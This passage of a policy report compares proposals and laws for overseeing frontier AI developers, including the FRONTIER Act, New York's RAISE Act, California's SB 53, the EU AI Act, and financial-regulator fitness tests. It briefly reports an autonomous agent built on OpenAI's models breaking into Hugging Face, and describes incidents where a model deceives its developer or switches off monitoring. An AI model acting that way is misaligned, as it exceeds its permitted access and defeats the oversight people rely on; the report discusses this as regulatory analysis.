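A covered company would publish a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it and certify each year that it had complied. Every six months it would report on the risks from its models, including substantially riskier ones it used only internally. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the company's best models and publish a review. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient.

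Under one of Anthropic's options, an agency could act if a company failed to complete its reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was too close to the company, or lacked enough time or access. It could also act if the company's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the company, bar it from releasing more frontier models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

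A ban on new releases comes close to suspending a license, although the company would not have needed permission to start. Anthropic also listed ways lawmakers could restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court or barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

In October, Anthropic's representatives took a draft bill to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters summary of Politico's reporting. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order,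 and no other part of the government could suspend a model.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. They would have to report any imminent risk they found within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

The word "imminent" could make the power much narrower than the one Anthropic described in June. For example, an evaluator might conclude that a model could help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus after a year of work. That could easily be a significant risk, but a judge might not consider it imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the main bill in the House.

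### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced that House bill on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put an under secretary of commerce in charge of frontier AI. It would add duties as developers grow:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or begun to, would publish a report when it deployed a new frontier model. It would also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.
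- A large developer would also publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the under secretary. A developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large developer would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether its safety measures were adequate, with a report at least every six months. This level requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months.

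If their finances stayed the same for three years, Northgate would be a very large developer and Pelican a large one. Dunmore's model is too small for the bill to apply. Pelican would have to hire an auditor to check that it followed its own safety framework, but it would not need a verifier to judge whether the framework was adequate, even if its model turned out to be more dangerous than Northgate's.

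Rep. Obernolte's office defended the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators. The bill lets the under secretary raise the compute and monetary thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. This addresses only half of the problem described in *Certified Safe*, because the thresholds may need to fall if dangerous models come to require less compute.

The bill would make it unlawful for a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a license, except that the registration clause lists no grounds on which the under secretary could reject a complete and truthful statement. A company that failed to register would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The penalty for breaking the reporting rules could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation, and the attorney general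 could ask a court to order compliance.

The disclosure statement would identify a private company's owners with stakes of 5 percent or more, and anyone who had held such a stake in the previous five years. The company would have to renew the statement every year, or sooner if the information materially changed. A publicly traded company would need to list only owners with at least 50 percent.

If a foreign investment fund owned 20 percent of a developer, the company's statement would include the fund while the company was private but not after it went public. Securities law would still require the fund to disclose a stake that large, but the under secretary would have to look for that disclosure outside the statement. The gap could soon matter, since Bloomberg reported in July that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering stock market listings within the next year.

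The FRONTIER Act applies its licensing and continuing fitness review to verifiers rather than developers. Before granting a license, the under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for assessing models. She must revoke the license if the verifier loses its independence, materially departs from its plan or relies on methods that new technology has made obsolete. A verifier can also lose its license if models it has verified prove inadequately safe, unless it identified the problem and the developer failed to make the recommended repairs.

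LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own substantive duties on reporting incidents, hiring outside auditors and disclosing risks. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state could then, for example, require incident reports within 24 hours instead of 72. By late November, Trahan had not released the full text of the revision.

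Also on July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if an operator offered them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

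Lieu and Moran acted two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their bill would probably not have covered the break-in, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others.

### Models, procedures and people

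As the table shows, most of these plans would review a company's models and something about the company itself, usually its safety procedures.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Does it review the firm or only its models? | Strongest consequence for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | Company proposal | The firm's safety procedures at first; substantive audits of models later | None specified |
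| Hassabis's standards body | Personal proposal | Only models | Exclusion of a model from the US market, once the tests are compulsory |
| Treasury-backed plan | Under White House review in July; no public text | Models; other details unclear | Unknown |
| Thomas's July design | Personal proposal | Both | Substantial fines and suspension of a released model |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | Both | Unspecified penalties, but no power to block a release |
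| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Both | Ban on further releases, or limits on models in use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Shown privately to lawmakers | Both | Court order suspending a model |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee, with a revision in preparation | Both, with most attention to the firm | Fines and court orders for breaking the reporting rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Only AI systems | Shutdown order, with fines for defying it |
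| White House Accord | In effect, but voluntary | The firm's internal controls | None in law |

In a true fitness test, the regulator would look beyond procedures to the records of the owners and executives, and to whether the company had enough money to keep its safety promises. Suppose Pelican's investors sell the company to a businessman who hid dangerous test results from regulators at his previous firm, but its model and written procedures stay the same.

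If Pelican were a brokerage, the new owner's record could count against its fitness. Under Hassabis's plan, the body would test Pelican's model, which would pass. Under the FRONTIER Act, Pelican would have to add the businessman's name to its disclosure statement, but the registration clause would not let the under secretary reject him. The agency in Anthropic's framework could act on missing reports, flawed evaluations or a finding of significant risk, but not on a change of owner. Thomas's examiners might watch Pelican more closely, but he does not give them the power to reject an owner.

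Some of the proposals address individuals as well as companies. Hassabis would encourage companies to vet key personnel but would not require it. Thomas suggests that the safety officers who sign off on a company's tests might need a license from the self-regulatory body. An officer who approved a false report could lose the right to do the same job at any member company. The licensing requirement would not apply to chief executives, even if they had pressed the officer to sign.

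The bar on operating in Thomas's April article came closest to a power to revoke a developer's license. Anthropic's proposed ban on further releases would end when a developer corrected its violation. The other plans for stopping a release or shutting down a system apply to particular models, so the developer could keep working on its next one.

Politics helps explain why so few of these plans include licensing. Kahn noted that the Trump administration had repeatedly opposed an AI licensing regime, and he thought a private body with voluntary membership at first might be the kind of plan most likely to win the president's approval. The largest developers, which would be the first to undergo a fitness review, also wrote several of the proposals.

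### The White House Accord and the next Congress

The administration has so far relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A regulator could build a fitness review around these features of the firm. But the accord has no legal force, so the government could not punish a company for ignoring it.

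On October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The group has 120 days, until February 1, 2027, to make its recommendations.

By then a new Congress will be sitting. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expected them to press for legislation on the safety of frontier models, but cautioned in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

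Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would let states keep stricter rules. He will have more influence over the House's agenda from January, because Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus.

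## What frontier developers must already register, report and disclose

From January 1, 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require the largest AI companies to have a form on file with the state before they develop or run a frontier model there. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. California has had a similar law since January 2026, though without registration, and Illinois has one that takes effect at the same time as New York's. The European Union regulates the largest models through its AI Act.

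### Registering in New York

The New York State Senate's final text of the Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. It becomes a "large" frontier developer, and has to register, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it also covers a California company with customers in Manhattan.

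Of the three invented companies, only Northgate, with its popular chatbot, would have to register. It could not avoid registering by moving its laboratory into a separate company, because the Act adds up the revenue of companies under common control. Pelican, the startup with few customers, is a frontier developer but not a large one. Dunmore, the accounting software company, built a model that is too small to count as a frontier model.

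Pelican might be able to leave the Act's coverage entirely by having an older model write much of its training data. The Act counts the computing used for the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications, but it does not mention computing used to generate training data.

The registration form is called a disclosure statement. It must give:

- the company's name and any other names it does business under;
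- its main address and the address of every office in New York;
- its owners, under the rules described below;
- three people whom officials can contact.

A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners with at least 50 percent. The FRONTIER Act uses the same percentages, so most large investors would likewise no longer appear on New York's form once a developer went public.

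The statutory list doesn't include directors or executives, anyone's disciplinary record, the company's finances or the names of its models. Suppose the businessman who hid dangerous test results at his last firm bought a private developer that had to register. His name would appear in the statement, but the Act does not require the statement to mention what he did. The state could ask, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that receives it. But the Act gives officials no express power to reject the statement if the answer alarms them.

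A company must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if it transfers ownership of the model or if the reported information materially changes. For example, if an investor bought 30 percent of a private developer six months after it registered, the developer would probably have to renew early. The Act does not set a deadline for early renewal or define a material change, but the office could do both through its power to make rules.

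### The office that receives the filings

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) administers the Act. It is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The large developers pay for the office, including its indirect costs, in pro rata shares, but the Act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $12 million a year and six companies registered, equal shares would be $2 million each, while under shares based on revenue the biggest companies would pay most of the cost.

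New York's Act shows that a legislature can charge the industry for its own supervision without creating a self-regulatory body. The state hires the staff and writes the rules, and the developers who pay get no seat or vote. FINRA's members also pay for their regulator, but they elect some of its governors.

New York opened its online registration portal on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and companies have until January 1 to register. Hochul had announced the November start on September 21, as Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported. DIGIT, the state's AI oversight office, was barely ready. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported its first full-time appointment only seven weeks before the portal opened. A small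 staff could manage a list of a few companies, but DIGIT will also have to understand their risk assessments.

A company that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A company that doesn't file must also pay the assessments it owes. If it didn't file for all of 2027, it could therefore owe $365,000 in daily penalties, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The attorney general may also be able to seek a much larger penalty, because the Act lets her sue a large developer that fails to transmit a required document, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

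The RAISE Act bars an unregistered large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, but does not itself provide for a court order to make it stop. The attorney general might be able to seek one under Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which lets her ask a court to halt persistent illegality in a business, because the Act preserves remedies under existing law. A judge might still hesitate to shut down a chatbot because its developer had failed to register. When the portal opened, a state spokesperson would not explain how officials planned to act against companies that failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

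### Safety frameworks that companies write themselves

A large developer must also publish a framework on its website explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

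The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

Under the Act, the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, but the developer decides what to promise in it. If Northgate committed to having outside biologists test every new model for six weeks, stopping after four would break the law. A rival that promised only to consult outside experts "where appropriate" could test for two days and comply. The penalty may therefore encourage companies to promise less, although the requirement to describe their practices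 "in detail" limits how vague they can be.

Officials may not see the whole framework either. A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the redacted material for five years. The Act does not expressly let DIGIT inspect that material, though the office may consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks.

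A new research center at Binghamton University, a state university, will help DIGIT review the frameworks and will also test advanced AI systems. More than 80 scientists support the center, but it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. That would exclude a model that a developer has so far used only internally.

### Reports on models and on their internal use

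A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on those uses, the company's website and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Many companies already publish a "system card" with much of this information when they release a model, which meets the Act's requirement if it contains the required items.

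The report is due by the time the model is released. Northgate could therefore publish both at the same time, leaving officials no time to read about the risks before the public began using the model. If Northgate needed a license to deploy, it would have to wait for a decision before releasing the model.

Using a model internally doesn't count as "deploying" it, so a separate duty covers internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use, unless the office agrees to another schedule. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the department's guidance gives companies 30 days from the end of each quarter, so a summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by April 30.

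These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's freedom of information law, but DIGIT may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Officials could learn early about a dangerous model from the summaries, but the company chooses the tests and writes the summary, and the Act gives the office no power to run its own tests or send in inspectors. A FINRA examiner, by contrast, can look at a brokerage's records instead of relying on its description of them.

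### Incidents with a 72-hour deadline

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to DIGIT within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to Infobae, this warning does not replace the report to DIGIT.

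The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior.

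Northgate would therefore not have to report the theft of its best model's weights until the theft had hurt someone. By then the state would have lost the chance to prepare for what the thieves might do. Similarly, these rules would have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face by an agent built on its models only if the break-in caused bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, or if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the last item describes.

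A developer that learns more after first reporting an incident "may" file an amended report, but it must update its disclosure statement. New York therefore requires an update when a developer gains a new 5 percent shareholder, but not when it discovers that an incident was worse than it first appeared. DIGIT could correct this through its rulemaking power, which expressly covers information about what happens after an incident. DIGIT must review every incident report from a developer, and from 2028 it will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

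Pelican has to report incidents too, but the Act's main penalty clause applies only to large developers. If Pelican concealed a serious incident, it would break the law without risking the $1 million fine. The legislature may have wanted to spare small companies, but a startup with a dangerous model and little revenue would have less reason to be honest with the state.

### California's reports and Illinois's audits

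California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York borrowed much of it for its RAISE Act. The two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They use the same computing and revenue thresholds. A company that has written a framework for California can generally publish the same one for New York.

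Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to Mondaq. SB 53 also requires them to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If Northgate discovered at 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027, that a model had deceived its engineers and switched off their monitoring, in a way that met both states' definitions, it would have to report to New York by 9 a.m. on March 4 but would have until March 16 to tell California.

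Under California's SB 53, large developers also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers, who may know about problems that a company has left out of its reports. California doesn't require developers to register or list their owners.

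Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the beginning of 2027. The Paypers reported that it contains duties similar to California's and adds independent audits of safety compliance. The audits will be annual from 2028. An auditor can catch a company that claims to have run tests it skipped, and neither New York nor California requires an outside check of such claims. But compliance audits have the same weakness as the procedural audits in Google's plan, because a company can comply fully with an undemanding framework.

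Two California bills addressed the private organizations that might do this checking. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, was close to Ball's plan for voluntary certification. The attorney general would authorize private bodies to decide whether AI products were safe enough to certify, and certified developers would gain a defense in some lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, was mainly a way for the state to identify AI auditors, who would have to enroll with a state agency. It also gave the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither version required developers to get permission before building a model. These versions show what legislators considered, but what California delegates depends on the final wording of a statute.

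The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would override many of these state duties.

### Notice to the European Commission

The European Union's AI Act reaches more models than the state laws do. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a danger large enough to affect the whole European market, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act has no revenue threshold, so if all three invented companies offered their models in Europe, it would cover Dunmore's bookkeeping model as well as the other two. Pelican's workaround would also fail, because the Act's preamble counts computing used to produce synthetic training data.

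Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The company may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects that argument, the model stays under the stricter rules, but the company can continue training it.

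Those rules require the company to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. In 2025, independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that sets out these duties in more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show another way that it meets its duties under the Act.

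A company that follows the code's chapter on safety gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and sends any update within five business days of confirming it. It must reassess the framework at least once a year. It also submits a report on each model by the time it puts the model on the market, though it can sometimes get a short extension. It generally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, so the office gets a regular review even when the company reports no incident.

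The code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health. The cybersecurity category includes theft of a model's weights, so Northgate might have to tell Brussels within five days about a theft that it never had to report to New York or California.

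If the problem remains unresolved, the company must report again at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. New York leaves follow-up reports to the developer's discretion.

### When Brussels can act

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Companies that had put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

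The Commission can demand documents and, if they don't settle the matter, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model's programming interface or source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the danger. It can also ask the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

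A company that refuses what the Act calls a "request" can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Northgate, with revenue of $6 billion, could be fined up to $180 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in New York. Pelican's annual revenue is only $60 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, a large share of that revenue.

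### Permission to develop

None of these laws expressly gives an authority the power to refuse a company permission to develop AI, or to withdraw that permission later. New York's law comes closest, because a large developer may not operate there without a current filing. But the law states no grounds on which DIGIT can reject a complete and truthful filing, so the requirement is registration rather than licensing. California's law penalizes breaches, and Illinois's law imposes similar duties and adds an auditor.

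The Commission has the strongest power over a finished model, because it can order the model's withdrawal from the market. This resembles revoking a license to deploy, although the company needed no approval to start selling. The order would apply to that model in Europe, and the company could keep training its successor. The order would have to be based on the model's risks or a breach of the company's duties, so a change of owner would not be enough by itself.

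New York could acquire a stronger power later. Infobae reported in September that the state was considering whether to require a kill switch for advanced models. For now, these are the main duties in New York, California and the EU:

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | A large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York | File before doing so, from January 1, 2027; renew every two years or after a material change | DIGIT | $1,000 a day plus unpaid assessments; possibly the larger penalties below |
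| RAISE Act | Release of a new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | The public | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; large developers only |
| RAISE Act | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless DIGIT agrees otherwise | DIGIT | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | DIGIT; a public safety authority for the 24-hour warning | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; large developers only |
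| SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | The public | $1 million per violation; large developers only |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a public safety authority for the 24-hour warning | $1 million per violation; large developers only |
| EU AI Act | A model reaches 10^25 operations, or the company learns that it will | Two weeks | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
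| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident | Without undue delay; two to fifteen days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same fine, for breaching the Act |
| EU AI Act | Commission request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Set case by case | The company must carry it out | The same fine |

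## How regulators judge whether a firm is fit

For decades, financial regulators have required firms to show that the people who run them are honest and competent. The AI laws in New York, California and the EU do not require this. A company's character consists of its people, systems and record, so financial regulators examine the records of those who control it, its legal history, its resources and controls, and its candor with officials.

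### What each kind of evidence shows

A control person is an owner, director or executive with enough power over a firm that the regulator considers their record when judging the firm. Regulators use different thresholds. Under US futures law, anyone who owns at least 10 percent of a corporation's voting shares is a control person. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) considers whether a firm's "close links", including anyone with 20 percent of its votes or capital, would hinder supervision. FINRA also checks whether a lender who supplies 5 percent or more of a brokerage's capital owes money to customers who won arbitration cases.

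A firm's own history includes its convictions, court orders, regulatory violations and lost licenses. This record stays with the firm when managers leave, but a new company has none. If the regulator did not also check the people in charge, someone who ran a dishonest firm could start again under another name.

A firm's resources and controls show whether it can obey the rules, whatever its intentions. An honest brokerage with one compliance officer for 300 salespeople will probably miss much of their misconduct.

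Candor matters because regulators get much of their information from the firms they judge. A director who hides an old tax penalty may hurt the firm's application more than the penalty would have, because officials then have to wonder what else the firm has left out.

### Brokerages and statutory disqualification

FINRA's rule on admitting new members, *1014. Department Decision*, sets 14 standards, and an applicant that meets them all is entitled to join. Many of the standards concern resources and controls, such as adequate offices, computer systems, financial controls, record-keeping and training. Each supervisor must have at least one year of direct experience in the area she will supervise, or two years in a related one.

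For the capital standard, the SEC sets a minimum, but FINRA can require more. It may consider, for example, how much the firm would need to cover its expenses, net of revenue, for at least 12 months. A new brokerage that expected to spend $200,000 a month and earn $150,000 would need $600,000 to cover a year's losses.

The standard closest to a test of character requires the firm and its people to be capable of obeying the law and observing "high standards of commercial honor". FINRA looks at their criminal, regulatory and employment records. It presumes it should reject the application if, for example, another regulator has revoked someone's license, or an employer has fired someone for cause after investigating a possible securities violation. An open regulatory investigation can also create the presumption. The applicant can overcome the presumption by showing that it meets all 14 standards.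 FINRA later proposed to extend the presumption to applicants facing pending arbitration claims, according to the SEC.

Statutory disqualification is stricter. It is a bar that follows by law from a listed event, and it applies to existing members and their staff as well as applicants. FINRA gives the main events:

- a felony conviction, or one for certain misdemeanors, in the past ten years;
- a court injunction against a broad range of unlawful securities activities, however old;
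- a bar, a current suspension or the loss of a registration;
- a finding that a person willfully broke securities or futures law, failed to supervise someone who did, or made certain false statements to a regulator;
- certain final orders from state securities, banking and insurance authorities.

A disqualified person generally cannot work for a brokerage in any capacity without approval, and a firm has to sponsor her. The firm pays FINRA $5,000 and describes the job she would do and how it would supervise her. FINRA's staff consider how serious the disqualifying event was, how long ago it happened and whether she has misbehaved since. They also look at the disciplinary records of the firm and her proposed supervisor. Almost every approval comes with a plan of heightened supervision, and examiners periodically check that the firm is following it.

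If the staff recommend denial, the firm can have a hearing before members of a committee of the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body. The council makes the final decision unless FINRA's board takes up the case. The firm can then appeal a denial to the SEC within 30 days. An approval goes to the SEC, which must review and acknowledge it before it takes effect.

An employee who becomes disqualified while working at a firm may be able to stay while FINRA decides whether the firm can keep her. The firm must apply promptly and supervise her more closely in the meantime. This exception does not cover anyone a regulator has barred or suspended. A firm that neither dismisses a disqualified employee nor applies to keep her becomes ineligible for membership itself.

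A brokerage that is itself disqualified can apply to remain a member in much the same way, unless it was disqualified because of a bar, revocation or expulsion.

### Futures firms and "other good cause"

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat or oil, at a fixed price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates the firms that handle these contracts for customers. It has delegated much of the work of registering them to the National Futures Association (NFA), a self-regulatory organization (SRO).

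The Commodity Exchange Act separates the grounds for refusing a firm into two lists, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Registration of commodity dealers and associated persons; regulation of registered entities*. For the more clear-cut grounds, the CFTC can refuse, restrict or suspend a registration after giving notice, without a hearing. For the rest, it must offer a hearing first, although the applicant stays unregistered until the case ends. The main grounds are:

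| Subject | Notice is enough | The CFTC must first offer a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Felonies | Convictions in the past ten years for crimes that arose in the financial industry or involved fraud, theft or similar dishonesty | Older convictions and other felonies |
| Regulatory violations | Violations in the past ten years that involved fraud or similar dishonesty, as found in a government case | Other violations of futures or securities law; failure to supervise someone who broke it |
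| Earlier registrations | A revocation, a suspension still in force, or a refusal in the past five years | A current suspension or expulsion by an SRO or a comparable foreign regulator |
| False statements | Willful falsehoods in the application about disqualifying events | Willful falsehoods in later reports or proceedings |
| Financial requirements | None | Failure to meet the minimum |
| Principals | A principal has a disqualification from this column | The CFTC has refused, or could refuse, to register a principal |
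| Anything else | None | "Other good cause" |

In futures regulation, a control person is called a "principal." The term covers a corporation's officers and directors, its 10 percent shareholders and anyone else with a controlling influence over its regulated business. A firm with no violations of its own can therefore lose its registration because of one director.

The Act authorizes the CFTC to use the grounds that need no hearing, but does not require it to. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 C.F.R. Appendix A to Part 3*, the CFTC explains that it will generally not rely on violations found in a settlement if the settlement says they cannot be the sole basis for action against a person's registration. It did not want to discourage people from settling. As a result, two people who committed the same fraud might be treated differently because one had a lawyer who negotiated better wording.

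CFTC staff have also agreed not to act against an unregistered firm solely because earlier regulatory actions had disqualified it, as long as it met their other conditions.

The phrase "other good cause" covers conduct that the lists leave out. The CFTC's examples include disrupting a market, using a name that misleadingly suggests the firm is an exchange, losing a state insurance or real estate license, and ignoring questions about an application. The CFTC (1996) added applying for registration after promising in a settlement not to.

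The CFTC goes well beyond these examples and can act on any conduct that shows dishonesty, financial irresponsibility or a potential disregard for the rules, even if it has never led to a court or agency case. In the 1970s, the CFTC cited good cause when it sought to deny registration to British American, an options dealer. Among other charges, it accused the firm of deceiving customers about risks and expected profits, according to a court opinion on Justia.

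### Threshold conditions and senior managers in the UK

A UK financial firm needs official permission to carry on regulated activities. The FCA's *Threshold Conditions* (2024) lists five conditions for holding that permission. They concern where the firm has its offices, whether the FCA can supervise it effectively, and its resources, suitability and business model. Banks and insurers must also satisfy the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England.

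Suitability is the main test of character. The firm must be "a fit and proper person having regard to all the circumstances". Those circumstances include its connections with other people, the complexity of its business, how it has responded to the FCA's requests for information, and the skill and honesty of its managers.

The FCA's *COND 2.5 Suitability* gives many examples of what officials may consider, including whether the firm has been open with regulators, whether it has effective controls against financial crime, and whether its board understands the business. Officials can also consider the convictions, bankruptcies and lost licenses of people connected with the firm, and even whether any of them has been asked to resign from a job. The FCA emphasizes the firm itself, but doubts about the people connected with it can be enough to make it unsuitable.

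Senior managers need individual approval from the FCA. Before applying for it, a firm must satisfy itself that the candidate is fit and proper for the job. The FCA may approve the candidate only if it reaches the same conclusion. Some less senior employees do not need the FCA's approval, but the firm must assess and certify them once a year.

In the FCA's *Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (2026), the agency names three main considerations:

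- **Honesty, integrity and reputation.** The FCA considers criminal, civil and disciplinary matters, and whether the candidate has been truthful with regulators. It also looks at the records of businesses she has been involved with. The firm should contact her previous employers.
- **Competence and capability.** The candidate needs suitable training and experience, and enough time to do the job.
- **Financial soundness.** Unpaid court debts and bankruptcy count against a candidate. Having little money does not, and the FCA does not normally ask for a statement of assets.

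The UK test has no equivalent of statutory disqualification, so a conviction does not automatically lead to rejection. The FCA's *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation* kept that position after an update in September 2026. Officials weigh how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened, how relevant it is to the job, how the candidate explains it and whether she has reformed. They can withdraw a manager's approval if they later conclude that she is no longer fit.

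### A clean firm hires a sanctioned executive

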